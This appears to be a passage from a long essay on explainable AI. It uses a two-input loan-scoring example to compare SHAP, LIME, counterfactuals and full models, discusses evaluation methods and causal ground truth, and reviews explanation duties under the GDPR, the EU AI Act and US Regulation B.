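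Showing the AI's confidence beside its advice can also harm decisions. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 28 healthcare professionals on breast cancer decisions. High confidence scores increased their trust so much that they over-relied on the AI and became less accurate. A confidence score is therefore not a safe replacement for an explanation, even though it worked as well as one in the experiments with beer reviews.

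Experience may explain some of the variation. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites work by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly. A new loan officer might likewise learn from an explanation what an experienced colleague would already have noticed. But beginners are also less able to recognise when an explanation is wrong.

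### Long-term use, debugging and appeals

Nearly all of this evidence comes from short experiments. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment that is large by the field's standards, with 101 radiologists and 2,020 assessments. Even so, each radiologist assessed only about 20 cases, and the paper calls the work a proof of concept. Experiments this short can't show how people's use of explanations changes over time. Over a year, a loan officer might learn from explanations where the bank's model tends to go wrong, or might stop reading them. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* still calls for prospective studies that compare predictions alone with predictions plus explanations.

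Explanations may also teach people to decide better without the AI. Haag left out experiments that showed explanations only after a decision, to help with the next one. The pooled results also exclude tasks in which people estimate a quantity, such as a price, and do not measure speed.

Debugging is different because an engineer can test a suspicion by rerunning the model. Fok and Weld limit their argument to people deciding individual cases with an AI's advice, and think explanations may be better suited to finding faults in a model or auditing it. The effect size of $g$ = 0.09 was measured for people making classifications, so it is not evidence against using explanations for debugging or auditing.

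We also learn little from the pooled experiments about whether explanations help people contest decisions. An explanation may not make a loan officer more accurate, but it may still let a refused applicant notice that the bank has recorded someone else's debt. To measure that benefit, researchers would have to give explanations to some refused applicants and not to others, then count how many in each group got a mistaken refusal reversed.

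## What makes an explanation good, and how could it be measured?

A bank has to choose a standard before it can compare explanations of its loan refusals. The standard could be whether an explanation matches what the model computed, whether it helps the applicant understand the refusal, or whether it leads the applicant to take effective action, such as paying off the right debt. These standards can conflict, since an explanation may be accurate but teach the applicant nothing, or clear but wrong.

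### Truth to the model

Faithfulness often competes with plausibility, because people judge plausibility when they decide that an explanation seems right. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue. People who ask for an explanation want to understand how the model decided, not to be persuaded that it decided correctly. A bank that chose the letters explaining its decisions by how convincing applicants found them could end up discouraging justified complaints.

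*On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (2020) describes a list by the philosophers Ylikoski and Kuorikoski, in which a good explanation is robust to unimportant details, precise, widely applicable and easy to grasp. The list leaves out truth because they took it for granted that the explanation was true, as philosophers of science usually could. XAI researchers cannot assume this, since a post-hoc explanation is often only an approximation.

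Even a perfectly faithful explanation only describes the model. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, write the relation as

$$f\leftarrow h^*\leftarrow g^*$$

where $f$ is the real phenomenon, $h^*$ the model that approximates it and $g^*$ the explanation that approximates the model. Researchers check $h^*$ by comparing its predictions with real outcomes, and check $g^*$ by comparing it with $h^*$. Neither check examines how the phenomenon produces its outcomes. Suppose the bank's model predicted every default and SHAP described the model without error. The bank would know that the model relies on debts, but not that debts cause default, because an illness might cause both. A traced circuit has the same limit, since it gives more detail about the network and none about borrowers.

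Oh and Jin allow that an explanation can suggest a hypothesis about the world, provided that theory, experiments or other evidence support it.

### Can a false explanation give understanding?

Suppose the bank writes to the applicant, "The model took off 17 points for your income and 13 for your debts." It is true that both inputs lowered the score, by 30 points in total. But most readers would take the letter to mean that each input lowers the score by a fixed amount, which is false because 14 of the 30 points come from the combination of the two.

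Longo and colleagues distinguish three philosophical positions on whether such an account can give understanding:

- **Only true explanations can.** Kareem Khalifa and Michael Strevens hold this traditional view. An applicant who believes in the fixed amounts does not understand the refusal, however satisfied they feel.
- **Distorted or false accounts can too.** Peter Lipton and Catherine Elgin allow other routes to understanding. Elgin's phrase is "true enough": whether an account is acceptable depends on the wider argument or theory it belongs to.
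- **Some parts may be false, but not all.** Jonathan Kvanvig, Moti Mizrahi, and Adam Carter with Emma Gordon take positions of this kind.

How well the letter works as an explanation depends on what the applicant wants to know. If they want to know what counted against them, the fixed amounts hardly matter. A follower of Elgin could accept the amounts as a harmless simplification, and a follower of Strevens could say that the applicant understands the true part, which is that both inputs lowered the score. They would agree on what the applicant has learned, even if they disagreed about how to word it.

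If the question is "Would typical debts be enough?", the fixed amounts wrongly suggest another refusal. The answer now comes from the false part, and it is hard to see how the applicant could count as having understanding under any of the three positions. So for the bank, the philosophical dispute matters less than whether the falsehood affects the answer the applicant needs.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) contrasts Elgin with Lawler, who regards simplifications as tools for reaching understanding and not as part of it. It concludes that simplified models can help as long as people remember their limits. The applicant cannot do this, because the letter never mentioned any limits. *SIDEs* (2024) proposes judging methods by whether their distortions belong to a successful idealisation, like those in the natural sciences, or are deceptive. It finds that leading feature-importance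 methods and counterfactual explanations both fall short, and suggests remedies.

Philosophers writing about AI are divided in the same way. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher take the traditional view. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, proposes making understanding the goal and relaxing the requirement that explanations be true. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare a simplified model to a do-it-yourself kit that a trained user can use to answer "what if" questions and work out where the real system might fail. They doubt that giving someone such a model is the easiest way to explain a decision.

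There are also several kinds of understanding. A person can know why the score was 30, or how the model's parts fit together. They can also have *functional understanding*, which is knowing which outputs go with which inputs without knowing how the model computes them. Longo and colleagues think functional understanding might be enough for most users in many cases. For example, an applicant who knows that typical debts would bring the score to 50 has the information they need.

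Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose treating understanding as a set of abilities, which would make it testable. For example, the bank could show an applicant three altered applications and ask which ones the model would accept. Such a test is safer than asking people whether they understand, since the data scientists Kaur and colleagues watched overrated their own understanding.

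### Twelve properties

Nauta and colleagues describe an explanation's quality using twelve properties instead of a single grade. They collected the properties from earlier writing on what makes an explanation good, and grouped them by whether they mainly concern the explanation's content, its presentation or its user.

| Group | Property | What it means for the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | The explanation matches what the model computed |
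| Content | Completeness | It covers much of the model's behaviour |
| Content | Consistency | Identical applications get identical explanations |
| Content | Continuity | Nearly identical applications get similar ones |
| Content | Contrastivity | It shows why the score was 30 and not 50 |
| Content | Covariate complexity | It uses inputs, and combinations of inputs, that people can follow |
| Presentation | Compactness | It is short |
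| Presentation | Composition | Its format and wording are clear |
| Presentation | Confidence | It states how certain the model or the explanation is |
| User | Context | It suits the applicant's needs and knowledge |
| User | Coherence | It fits what the applicant already believes |
| User | Controllability | The applicant can question or correct it |

Correctness is faithfulness and coherence is close to plausibility, and Nauta and colleagues insist on measuring the two separately.

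They also distinguish two kinds of completeness. An explanation is *output-complete* if it reproduces the model's outputs, and *reasoning-complete* if it describes how the model reaches them. A simple model trained to imitate the bank's model might match every score and still reveal nothing about how the bank's model calculates them.

Some of the properties conflict. Adding detail makes an explanation more complete but less compact, and correcting it can make it less coherent to someone with mistaken beliefs. The list helps researchers notice what an evaluation has left out, but it does not weight the properties, so they cannot use it to decide which of two explanations is better overall.

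### Scoring four explanations of the refusal

The two-input loan model is small enough to show why the weights matter. The bank could give the applicant all four of the model's scores, the SHAP values, the LIME values, or the sentence "With typical debts, your score would have been 50." The table measures four things:

- **Faithfulness:** the average gap between the scores that a reader would work out from the explanation and the model's real scores. For SHAP and LIME, the reader starts from the base value and adds the attributions.
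- **Completeness:** how many of the four combinations of income and debts the explanation covers.
- **Compactness:** how many numbers the applicant has to read.
- **Usefulness for action:** how many of the two single changes that would win the loan a reader would correctly identify.

| Explanation | Average error | Cases covered | Numbers to read | Winning changes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model: 60, 50, 54, 30 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
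| SHAP: 60, −17, −13 | 3.5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| LIME: 67.9, −20.5, −16.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Counterfactual sentence: 50 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The full model does best on everything except compactness. This one has only two inputs with two settings each, but with 200 such inputs it would have about $1.6\times10^{60}$ scores, while SHAP would need 201 numbers and the counterfactual could still be one sentence. A regulator checking the whole model would care most about completeness, and an applicant would care most about usefulness and length, so they would rank the four differently.

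SHAP and LIME have the same average error, but SHAP reproduces the applicant's own score exactly and misses by 7 points when either input changes alone. LIME misses the applicant's score by 0.9 points and the scores after those changes by 2.6. A researcher will therefore prefer SHAP when testing faithfulness on the actual applicant and LIME when testing it on small changes to the inputs.

A defender of SHAP can argue that its values are exactly right if people read them only as average contributions. Whether an explanation is faithful therefore depends on how the reader interprets it, and most explanations come without a stated interpretation.

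The bank could rank explanations by a weighted sum of their scores on each property, but the ranking would depend on the weights, which come from the bank's view of what the explanation is for.

### Tests with and without people

The computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed three levels of evaluation in 2017, which Nauta and colleagues summarise:

- **Application-grounded:** domain experts use the explanations in a real application. The bank's own loan officers might assess applications with them.
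- **Human-grounded:** laypeople do a simplified version of the task, such as guessing which of two invented applicants the model would accept.
- **Functionally grounded:** nobody takes part. A calculation stands in for people, for example the number of inputs that the explanation mentions.

Tests without people are cheap and suit methods that are too immature or too risky to try on anyone. A small change of settings can also produce thousands of different explanations, far more than people could judge. Some researchers argue that user studies are misleading because participants tend to favour simple explanations that match their expectations, which penalises methods that accurately reflect a network's strange behaviour. User studies are also hard to replicate, and critics object to the low pay on the online platforms that supply many participants.

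People cannot see inside a model, so asking them whether an explanation is faithful is not a good test. A claim that an explanation helps someone understand or act still needs to be tested with people. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought calculated substitutes for user studies worked best after such studies had shown that people can interpret that kind of model.

Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest connecting the levels by treating a calculated measure as a hypothesis about a particular task and testing it on people before relying on it. For example, if the bank assumes that shorter explanations are better, it could show some applicants three inputs and others ten, then count how many in each group pick a change that would get them the loan. If the group shown three inputs does better, the bank can use length as a stand-in measure for that task, but it would have no reason to assume the same for auditors.

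### How often researchers test explanations on people

Three counts of the literature give very different answers.

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reported the lowest share of papers that tested explanations on people. The team found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a large research database. Of these, 253 had titles or abstracts containing terms that suggested tests on people. The team read those 253 and found that 128 had run such a test.

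| Count | Papers examined | How the researchers looked for tests on people | Share with tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduced a method at twelve conferences, 2014–2020 | Read the papers | 22% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 from three machine-learning conferences, 2023–2024 | Asked a language model about each paper | 11% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 from a database | Searched for keywords, then read 253 papers | 0.7% |

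The 0.7% figure is best read as a minimum. The search required a word like "user" or "human" just before a word like "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview", but the list of second words did not include "study". Suh and colleagues would therefore have counted a paper as untested if its abstract mentioned only "a user study with 50 participants", or if it described its experiment only in the main text.

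They correctly answer that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%, but the other two counts are about 16 and 31 times as high as theirs. Part of the difference is probably real, because the database covers many fields, and a paper that uses SHAP to study crop yields has less reason to test the explanation on people than one that introduces a new method. A direct check would be to read 300 of the 18,001 unmatched papers, chosen at random. If none had tested explanations on people, the share of all unmatched papers that did would probably be below 1%.

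The 11% is also uncertain because the language model may have misclassified some papers. Moshkovitz and colleagues compared its answers with their own on 25 randomly chosen questions about papers, and 88% matched. If the model wrongly answered "yes" for 12% of the papers without a user study, the result would be about 12% even if no paper had one. The errors may have been on other questions, but 25 checks spread over 20 questions are too few to tell.

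Nauta and colleagues have the most dependable figure for the share of papers that include user studies, though it covers only papers on new methods and ends in 2020. That share stayed near 20% throughout the period while the number of papers grew. Only 23% of the user studies involved domain experts, so about 5% of all the papers had a user study with experts. Of the papers that measured quality with numbers, 73 measured only one of the twelve properties, often coherence.

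Tests on people can also be too weak to be informative. Of the 128 studies that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative, such as an explanation with grammatical errors.

### Judging an explanation by its purpose

Since no ranking holds for everyone, one response is to stop looking for a general standard. *Explanatory pragmatism* (Nyrup and Robinson, 2022) proposes a context-dependent framework for medical AI. Moshkovitz and colleagues similarly ask authors to specify what they are explaining and to whom. In the loan example, the bank might state that its letters should help refused applicants find an affordable change that would win approval, then measure how many find one.

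This makes "good" measurable, but a purpose can itself be bad. If the bank wants fewer complaints, a soothing but false letter may serve that purpose well. The standard must therefore also require that the explanation not mislead the reader about the model. Success at a task doesn't show that an explanation meets this requirement, because even an unfaithful explanation can help people decide.

Measuring success can also be expensive. An experiment with two groups would need about 1,940 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as Haag's pooled estimate of 0.09. Few researchers can afford to recruit that many people to test one method on one task, and a result for loan officers would not show whether the method works for applicants.

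### Claims that could turn out false

Another proposal draws on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific claim must be *falsifiable*, meaning that some possible observation would show it to be wrong. Longo and colleagues complain that nobody has set criteria for when an explanation is incorrect. Without them, it is hard to hold developers to the explanations they provide, and a wrong explanation could shift blame onto an innocent person.

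The counterfactual sentence meets this demand well. If an engineer enters typical debts and the model gives a score of 44, the sentence is false. The SHAP value of −13 for debts rules out much less. It is compatible with a model whose score rises when debts fall slightly and with one whose score drops, as Bilodeau and colleagues proved for attributions of this kind. To turn it into a claim that can be tested and matters to the applicant, the bank would have to add a rule for reading it, such as "typical debts would raise your score by 13 points". That claim would be false, because the actual increase is 20 points.

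Moshkovitz and colleagues extend the demand for refutable claims from single explanations to whole papers, asking whether any experiment could refute a paper's main claim. "Our method helps trust" is too vague to refute, but a short experiment could refute "loan officers reject more wrong advice with our method than without it".

A claim can survive every test and still be worthless. Moshkovitz and colleagues make this point about counterfactuals that would require people to change their age. Falsifiability also helps only the people who can run the test, and applicants usually can't.

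### Foundations before methods

The broadest proposal is to change what researchers work on. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 77% of the 617 papers proposed a new method and only 11% formally defined what the explanations should achieve. They argue that the field should have agreed on aims and tests before inventing methods, and that its results do not build on one another because it did not.

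LIME's neighbourhood has no correct width unless the explanation has a stated aim. Researchers face the same difficulty when they choose how sparse a sparse autoencoder's features should be.

Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to prioritize four tasks: defining the aim of an explanation, specifying the properties it needs, testing those properties, and connecting the explanation to something people can do with it. They do not ask researchers to stop developing methods, and they exempt research on model internals whose main goal is scientific understanding.

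They consider three objections:

- **The existing methods may be too flawed to build on.** They reply that foundations need not mean theorems about today's methods. Clear goals and tests would apply to future methods as well.
- **New methods bring quicker benefits.** They accept that quick, unrigorous work can help practitioners, but think that good foundations would save more effort in the long run.
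- **Theory often comes later.** Deep learning succeeded long before anyone could explain why it worked, so explainable AI might do the same. They reply that deep learning researchers could see their progress, because prediction accuracy kept rising. Explainable AI has no comparable signal.

The last reply is persuasive, but it supports a narrower conclusion than theirs. Deep learning had an agreed score without an agreed definition of intelligence. Similarly, people built useful thermometers before physicists had a sound theory of heat. An agreed test for one question, such as which change would get a loan approved, might help explainable AI progress while the definition of "explanation" stays open.

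Counterfactual explanations also show the limits of definitions. Moshkovitz and colleagues praise them for having a precise mathematical objective, but that objective allows useless advice, such as to change one's age, unless someone adds a rule against it. Writing that rule requires knowing what applicants can change, which researchers tend to learn by trying methods out. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept this approach, saying that researchers can start from any of the four tasks as long as they eventually connect them.

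### A causal model as the missing ground truth

Karimi (2026) argues in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* that explanations do have a ground truth, contrary to the common view. He says this truth is a causal model of the system in question, and that researchers have made too little effort to find it.

A *structural causal model* has four parts:

$$\mathcal{M}=\langle \mathbf{U},\mathbf{V},\mathbf{F},P(\mathbf{U})\rangle$$

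$\mathbf{V}$ is the set of variables the model accounts for, such as income, debts and the loan score. $\mathbf{U}$ is the set of outside influences, such as the applicant's health. The equations $\mathbf{F}$ define how each variable in $\mathbf{V}$ depends on its causes, and $P(\mathbf{U})$ gives the probabilities of the outside influences. To answer a counterfactual question, an analyst works out which outside influences fit the applicant's actual record, changes one variable, and recalculates everything that depends on it.

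The result can differ from what the bank gets by rerunning its model. If an engineer raises the applicant's income to the typical level in the file and changes nothing else, the score is 54, which is the right answer if the income was mistyped. But if a better-paid job would also let the applicant bring their debts down to the typical level, the causal model gives a score of 60, which is the right answer for an applicant who takes such a job.

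Karimi sorts explanation into six questions, two each about the data, the model's workings and individual decisions. He proves that anyone with the true causal model can answer all six accurately and completely, under standard assumptions such as no unmeasured common causes. He also proves that anyone whose causal model differs from the true one will get at least one question wrong.

The theorems establish less than they seem to. Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that agrees with the true causal model, so unsurprisingly, having that model is enough to give such an answer. The second theorem assumes that answers to the six questions can distinguish any two causal models, which is nearly its conclusion. He replies that the theorems describe an ideal to aim for. Statisticians similarly define the best possible classifier, which they rarely have but can try to approximate.

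Karimi concedes that finding the causal model may be as hard as the original problem. Several causal models can fit the same data equally well, even with unlimited data, and only experiments can tell them apart. A hidden common cause can make two unrelated variables look like cause and effect. The data needed also grows very quickly with the number of variables. Karimi thinks facing this problem openly is better than continuing to produce methods nobody can check. He expects even approximate causal models to give more reliable advice than correlations.

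Oh and Jin's argument supports him on one point. If an explanation is supposed to show how the world works, evidence about the model is not enough, and someone has to investigate causes directly. A bank that advises an applicant to change jobs is making a claim about how the world works.

But many explanations concern only the bank's model, and for these the ground truth is available, because the model is a program whose inputs the engineer can change at will. Researchers disagree about explanations of it mainly because they want different things from a short summary, and a causal model can't determine what the summary should leave out. Karimi accepts part of this. He writes that even a perfect causal model of an image's pixels would not help until someone translated it into concepts that suit the audience.

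## What explanation does the law require?

European and American law already require a bank that refuses a loan to give the applicant some explanation of the refusal, even though researchers haven't agreed on what makes an explanation good. The requirements differ, so an explanation that satisfies one legal system may not satisfy the other.

### The dispute over the GDPR

Lawyers debating whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation rely mainly on three passages. Article 22 protects people from decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect them. A company may still make such decisions in some cases, for example when it needs them to enter into a contract, but it must then let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Recital 71, in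 the preamble, adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached".

In 2023 lawyers still disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to have one's own decision explained. Opponents pointed out that only the recital mentions an explanation. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves, and the legislators left explanation out of the safeguards in Article 22. Articles 13 and 14 also use the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved", and companies usually have to give that information before they decide anything. On that reading, the bank could publish a page stating that it scores income and debts, and never explain the applicant's 30. *The Right to Explanation* (2025) still reads the articles as giving rights to information but no substantive right to a detailed explanation.

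Supporters of a right to explanation based their case on the right to contest a decision, which is of little use to someone who does not know the reasons for it. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski's 2019 version of this argument. She argued that people with a right to correct errors need to see the errors, and people with a right against discrimination need to see which factors the company used.

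It was also unclear who had made the decision when one company calculated a score and another refused the customer. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the other company "draws strongly" on it. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the judgment did not determine how much the customer may find out.

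### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The CJEU answered that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment, but the company went to court, claiming the information was a trade secret. It had told CK only that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

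An Austrian court found in October 2019 that this was not enough, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, considered that the company had fulfilled its duty. CK sued again. The second court appointed an expert, who concluded that the company owed her four things: her data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which that value stays the same. To let her check these, the expert wanted the company to add a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

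The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the system works and the result it produced for them. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The explanation must be concise and in plain language, and the company must provide it even if its system is complicated.

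Neither a complex formula alone nor a description of every step satisfies the law. The judges reasoned that the right exists to let people contest the decision, and few people could do that with an equation. They suggested that a national court might accept a simpler account of how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation, although they did not use the term.

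The CJEU held that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer sees. Austrian law had normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the court ruled that a country may not fix the outcome in advance.

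The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation, but the judgment sets no test for faithfulness. CK did not get a right to other people's scores, so someone in her position would usually need an authority or a court to discover a false explanation. The GDPR lets data protection authorities demand all the information they need for their work, which could include the model.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

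Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains an explicit right to explanation. In the text published by the European Commission, a person may ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only if the organisation based the decision on a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which includes systems for hiring, education and, as the industry federation Leaseurope notes, assessing creditworthiness. Annex III also lists systems for critical infrastructure, but Article 86 excludes them.

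This right covers some decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR does not. A recital quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya refers to decisions based "mainly" on the system's output, so the right can still apply when a loan officer is involved.

The start date of Article 86 is complicated because the EU revised the AI Act's timetable. The European Commission proposed the changes in November 2025, and the Parliament and the Council adopted them in June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Under the amended dates in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, but most of the rules for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the amendment did not postpone. According to the law firm Steptoe (2026), dates the amendment does not address stay the same, so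 on the amendment's wording Article 86 already applies.

A bank could still resist a request by arguing that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027, because the postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that legislators could have said so if they wanted to delay the right. The amended text does not resolve this dispute. Older systems may be exempt for longer. Under the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, most high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules start are covered by the Act only if their design later changes significantly.

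For loans, Article 86 may matter little, because it applies only where no other EU law provides the right. BEUC accepts that it does not apply where the GDPR right does. Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that in credit scoring the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 applies instead. Article 18 of that directive entitles consumers to a clear explanation of any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, including its logic and its effect on the decision. Article 86 is therefore more likely to help a rejected job applicant. BEUC is a campaigning group, but it makes a natural argument that the CJEU's reading of "meaningful" in the GDPR should also apply to Article 86, since both laws use the word and both rights are meant to let people challenge decisions.

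### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American lenders work under a narrower rule. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses an applicant either to give the specific, principal reasons or to tell the applicant that they may ask for them. According to the regulation's text, as quoted on BankersOnline, the lender cannot give failure to reach the qualifying score as the reason.

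Under the official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out any principal one. It has to disclose a factor such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant cannot see what that has to do with creditworthiness. But it need not state how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can list "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. Disclosing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, according to the commentary.

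To pick the reasons, a lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average of all applicants, or with the average of those who only just passed. The choice can change the answer. Suppose a scorecard gives our applicant 30 points in total:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 25 | 15 |
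| Debts | 5 | 15 | 18 |
| Time in job | 15 | 20 | 17 |
| Total | 30 | 60 | 50 |

The largest shortfall is in income (15 points) when the comparison is with all applicants, but in debts (13 points) when it is with those who just passed. The commentary accepts either method, and any other that gives substantially similar results. SHAP users face the same choice when they pick a reference applicant. The commentary's methods also require each factor to have its own score, which is true of a scorecard but not of a model in which 14 points come from a combination of income and debts.

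In a May 2022 circular, the CFPB stated that lenders must give specific reasons even when they rely on complex algorithms (CFPB, 2022). A September 2023 circular addressed lenders who tick a reason on a sample form that does not match the real one (CFPB, 2023). The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal removed the explicit statement that complexity is no excuse, but the duty remains because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. The commentary still requires accurate reasons whatever scoring system a lender uses.

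According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), amendments in force since July 2026 remove the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its unequal effects on different groups. An applicant who learns that the model lowered their score because of their postcode now has a weaker basis for a complaint under Regulation B, even if the explanation is accurate.

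### Testing the loan explanations

The bank could send the applicant the SHAP values (−17 for income and −13 for debts), the LIME values (−20.5 and −16.5), the sentence "With typical debts, your score would have been 50", or the model's four scores. The table checks each explanation against the wording of each rule, assuming the bank sends nothing else.

| Explanation | GDPR after *Dun & Bradstreet* | Article 86, where it applies | US notice of reasons |
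|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP or LIME values | Probably not: they name the data, but few applicants could interpret the numbers | No: they omit the system's role in the decision | Probably, since the lender only has to name the factors |
| Counterfactual sentence | Possibly, but it does not mention that the model used income | No, for the same reason | Probably not: it leaves out income, a principal reason |
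| Full model | Possibly for four scores, but not for 200 inputs | No, for the same reason | Doubtful, because it does not pick out the reasons |

Counterfactual explanations meet the European court's standard best but do badly on the American one. An American notice could list only "income" and "existing debts", which would satisfy the regulation without telling the applicant how much debt to pay off. The American rule requires so little of an attribution that most errors would not matter. Even a wrong sign would be harmless, because the notice need not say whether a factor helped or hurt the applicant. But the attribution must rank the right factors at the top, and with 200 inputs, different methods often produce different lists.

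A short letter could probably satisfy all three rules:

> We score applications automatically, using applicants' income and existing debts, and refuse anyone who scores below 50. You scored 30. Both your income and your debts counted against you. You would have scored 54 with a typical income and your present debts, or 50 with typical debts and your present income.

The bank would also have to state the amount it means by "typical". Every number in the letter comes from running the model, not from SHAP or LIME. For a model with 200 inputs, the bank might use an attribution method to decide which changes to try, then check each one by rerunning the model before putting it in a letter. A readable model would make the letter easier to write, but handing over the scorecard without an explanation might not be enough under European law.

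Górski thinks that even such a letter would fall short, because it states what the model did without showing that the bank was entitled to do it. He argues that the right to explanation should include a legal justification, so a bank that counted an applicant's age against them would have to show why it may use age. Applicants can point to the Consumer Credit Directive, which limits creditworthiness assessments to relevant, accurate, necessary and proportionate information about a person's finances. A legal justification addresses whether it is right to hold something against the applicant, which no explanation method can answer. But it would not tell the applicant what the model had relied on, so Górski asks for both an explanation and a justification.

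### When the explainer has a stake in the outcome

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues against using post-hoc methods for these legal duties at all. It distinguishes cooperative settings, such as debugging, where everyone wants an accurate explanation, from adversarial ones, where the person explaining and the person asking have opposing interests. A loan refusal is adversarial because the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the decision, which gives the bank a reason to choose an explanation that is hard to challenge.

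Lying would be risky for the bank, but it may not need to lie. Bordt and colleagues argue that local post-hoc explanations are ambiguous enough for a company to influence them in ways that nobody can detect. Even the two-input loan model leaves plenty of room. The bank can compute SHAP values correctly against any of three reference applicants, all of whom would have received a loan:

| Reference applicant | Their score | Income | Debts |
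|---|---|---|---|
| Typical income and typical debts | 60 | −17 | −13 |
| The applicant's income, typical debts | 50 | 0 | −20 |
| Typical income, the applicant's debts | 54 | −24 | 0 |

The bank can attribute the decision to the debts alone, the income alone, or both, and each calculation is correct. If the postcode were one of the inputs, the bank could pick a reference applicant from the same postcode, and the postcode's attribution would be zero.

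Bordt and colleagues argue that testing the explanations does not help much. An outside examiner with little access can at best check whether an explanation is consistent with the decision, and the explanations in all three rows of the table are. An examiner with enough access to do more should test the model's decisions directly, which makes the explanation redundant.

Dun & Bradstreet's conduct fits their description of the incentives. The company defended its secrecy in court, and the information it gave CK did not match the assessment that lost her the contract.

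One reply is that the law can take some of these choices away from the bank. The American commentary already does this in part by requiring a lender to compare the applicant with an average, not with a borrower it picks for convenience. A regulator could go further and prescribe a single reference group. In Europe, the CJEU's ruling makes an explanation unlawful if it does not describe what the company actually did. An authority that obtains the model can check whether it does.

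Explanations can still be useful when an examiner is able to test the model, because no authority can examine every refusal and applicants need some reason to suspect a fault before they complain. BEUC therefore proposes a two-step process, in which a person first asks for an explanation and then complains to an authority if it suggests a breach. An explanation too unreliable to settle an investigation could still prompt one. However, this works only if the explanation contains something suspicious, which a careful bank would leave out.

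Counterfactuals are harder to manipulate than attributions because each one is either true or false of the model. The bank can still choose which to disclose, and might mention the change in debts but not the change in postcode. It would lose that choice if it had to run the model on changes that applicants chose, such as a different address, and report the resulting scores. The bank could limit the number of requests to protect its trade secrets.

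The bank would still choose the model, and therefore the criteria for who gets a loan. Bordt and colleagues argue that neither explanations nor regulation can fully force the owner of an opaque model to act in the public interest. They conclude that a society unwilling to leave the bank any discretion has to forbid opaque models for that decision and require readable or otherwise constrained ones.
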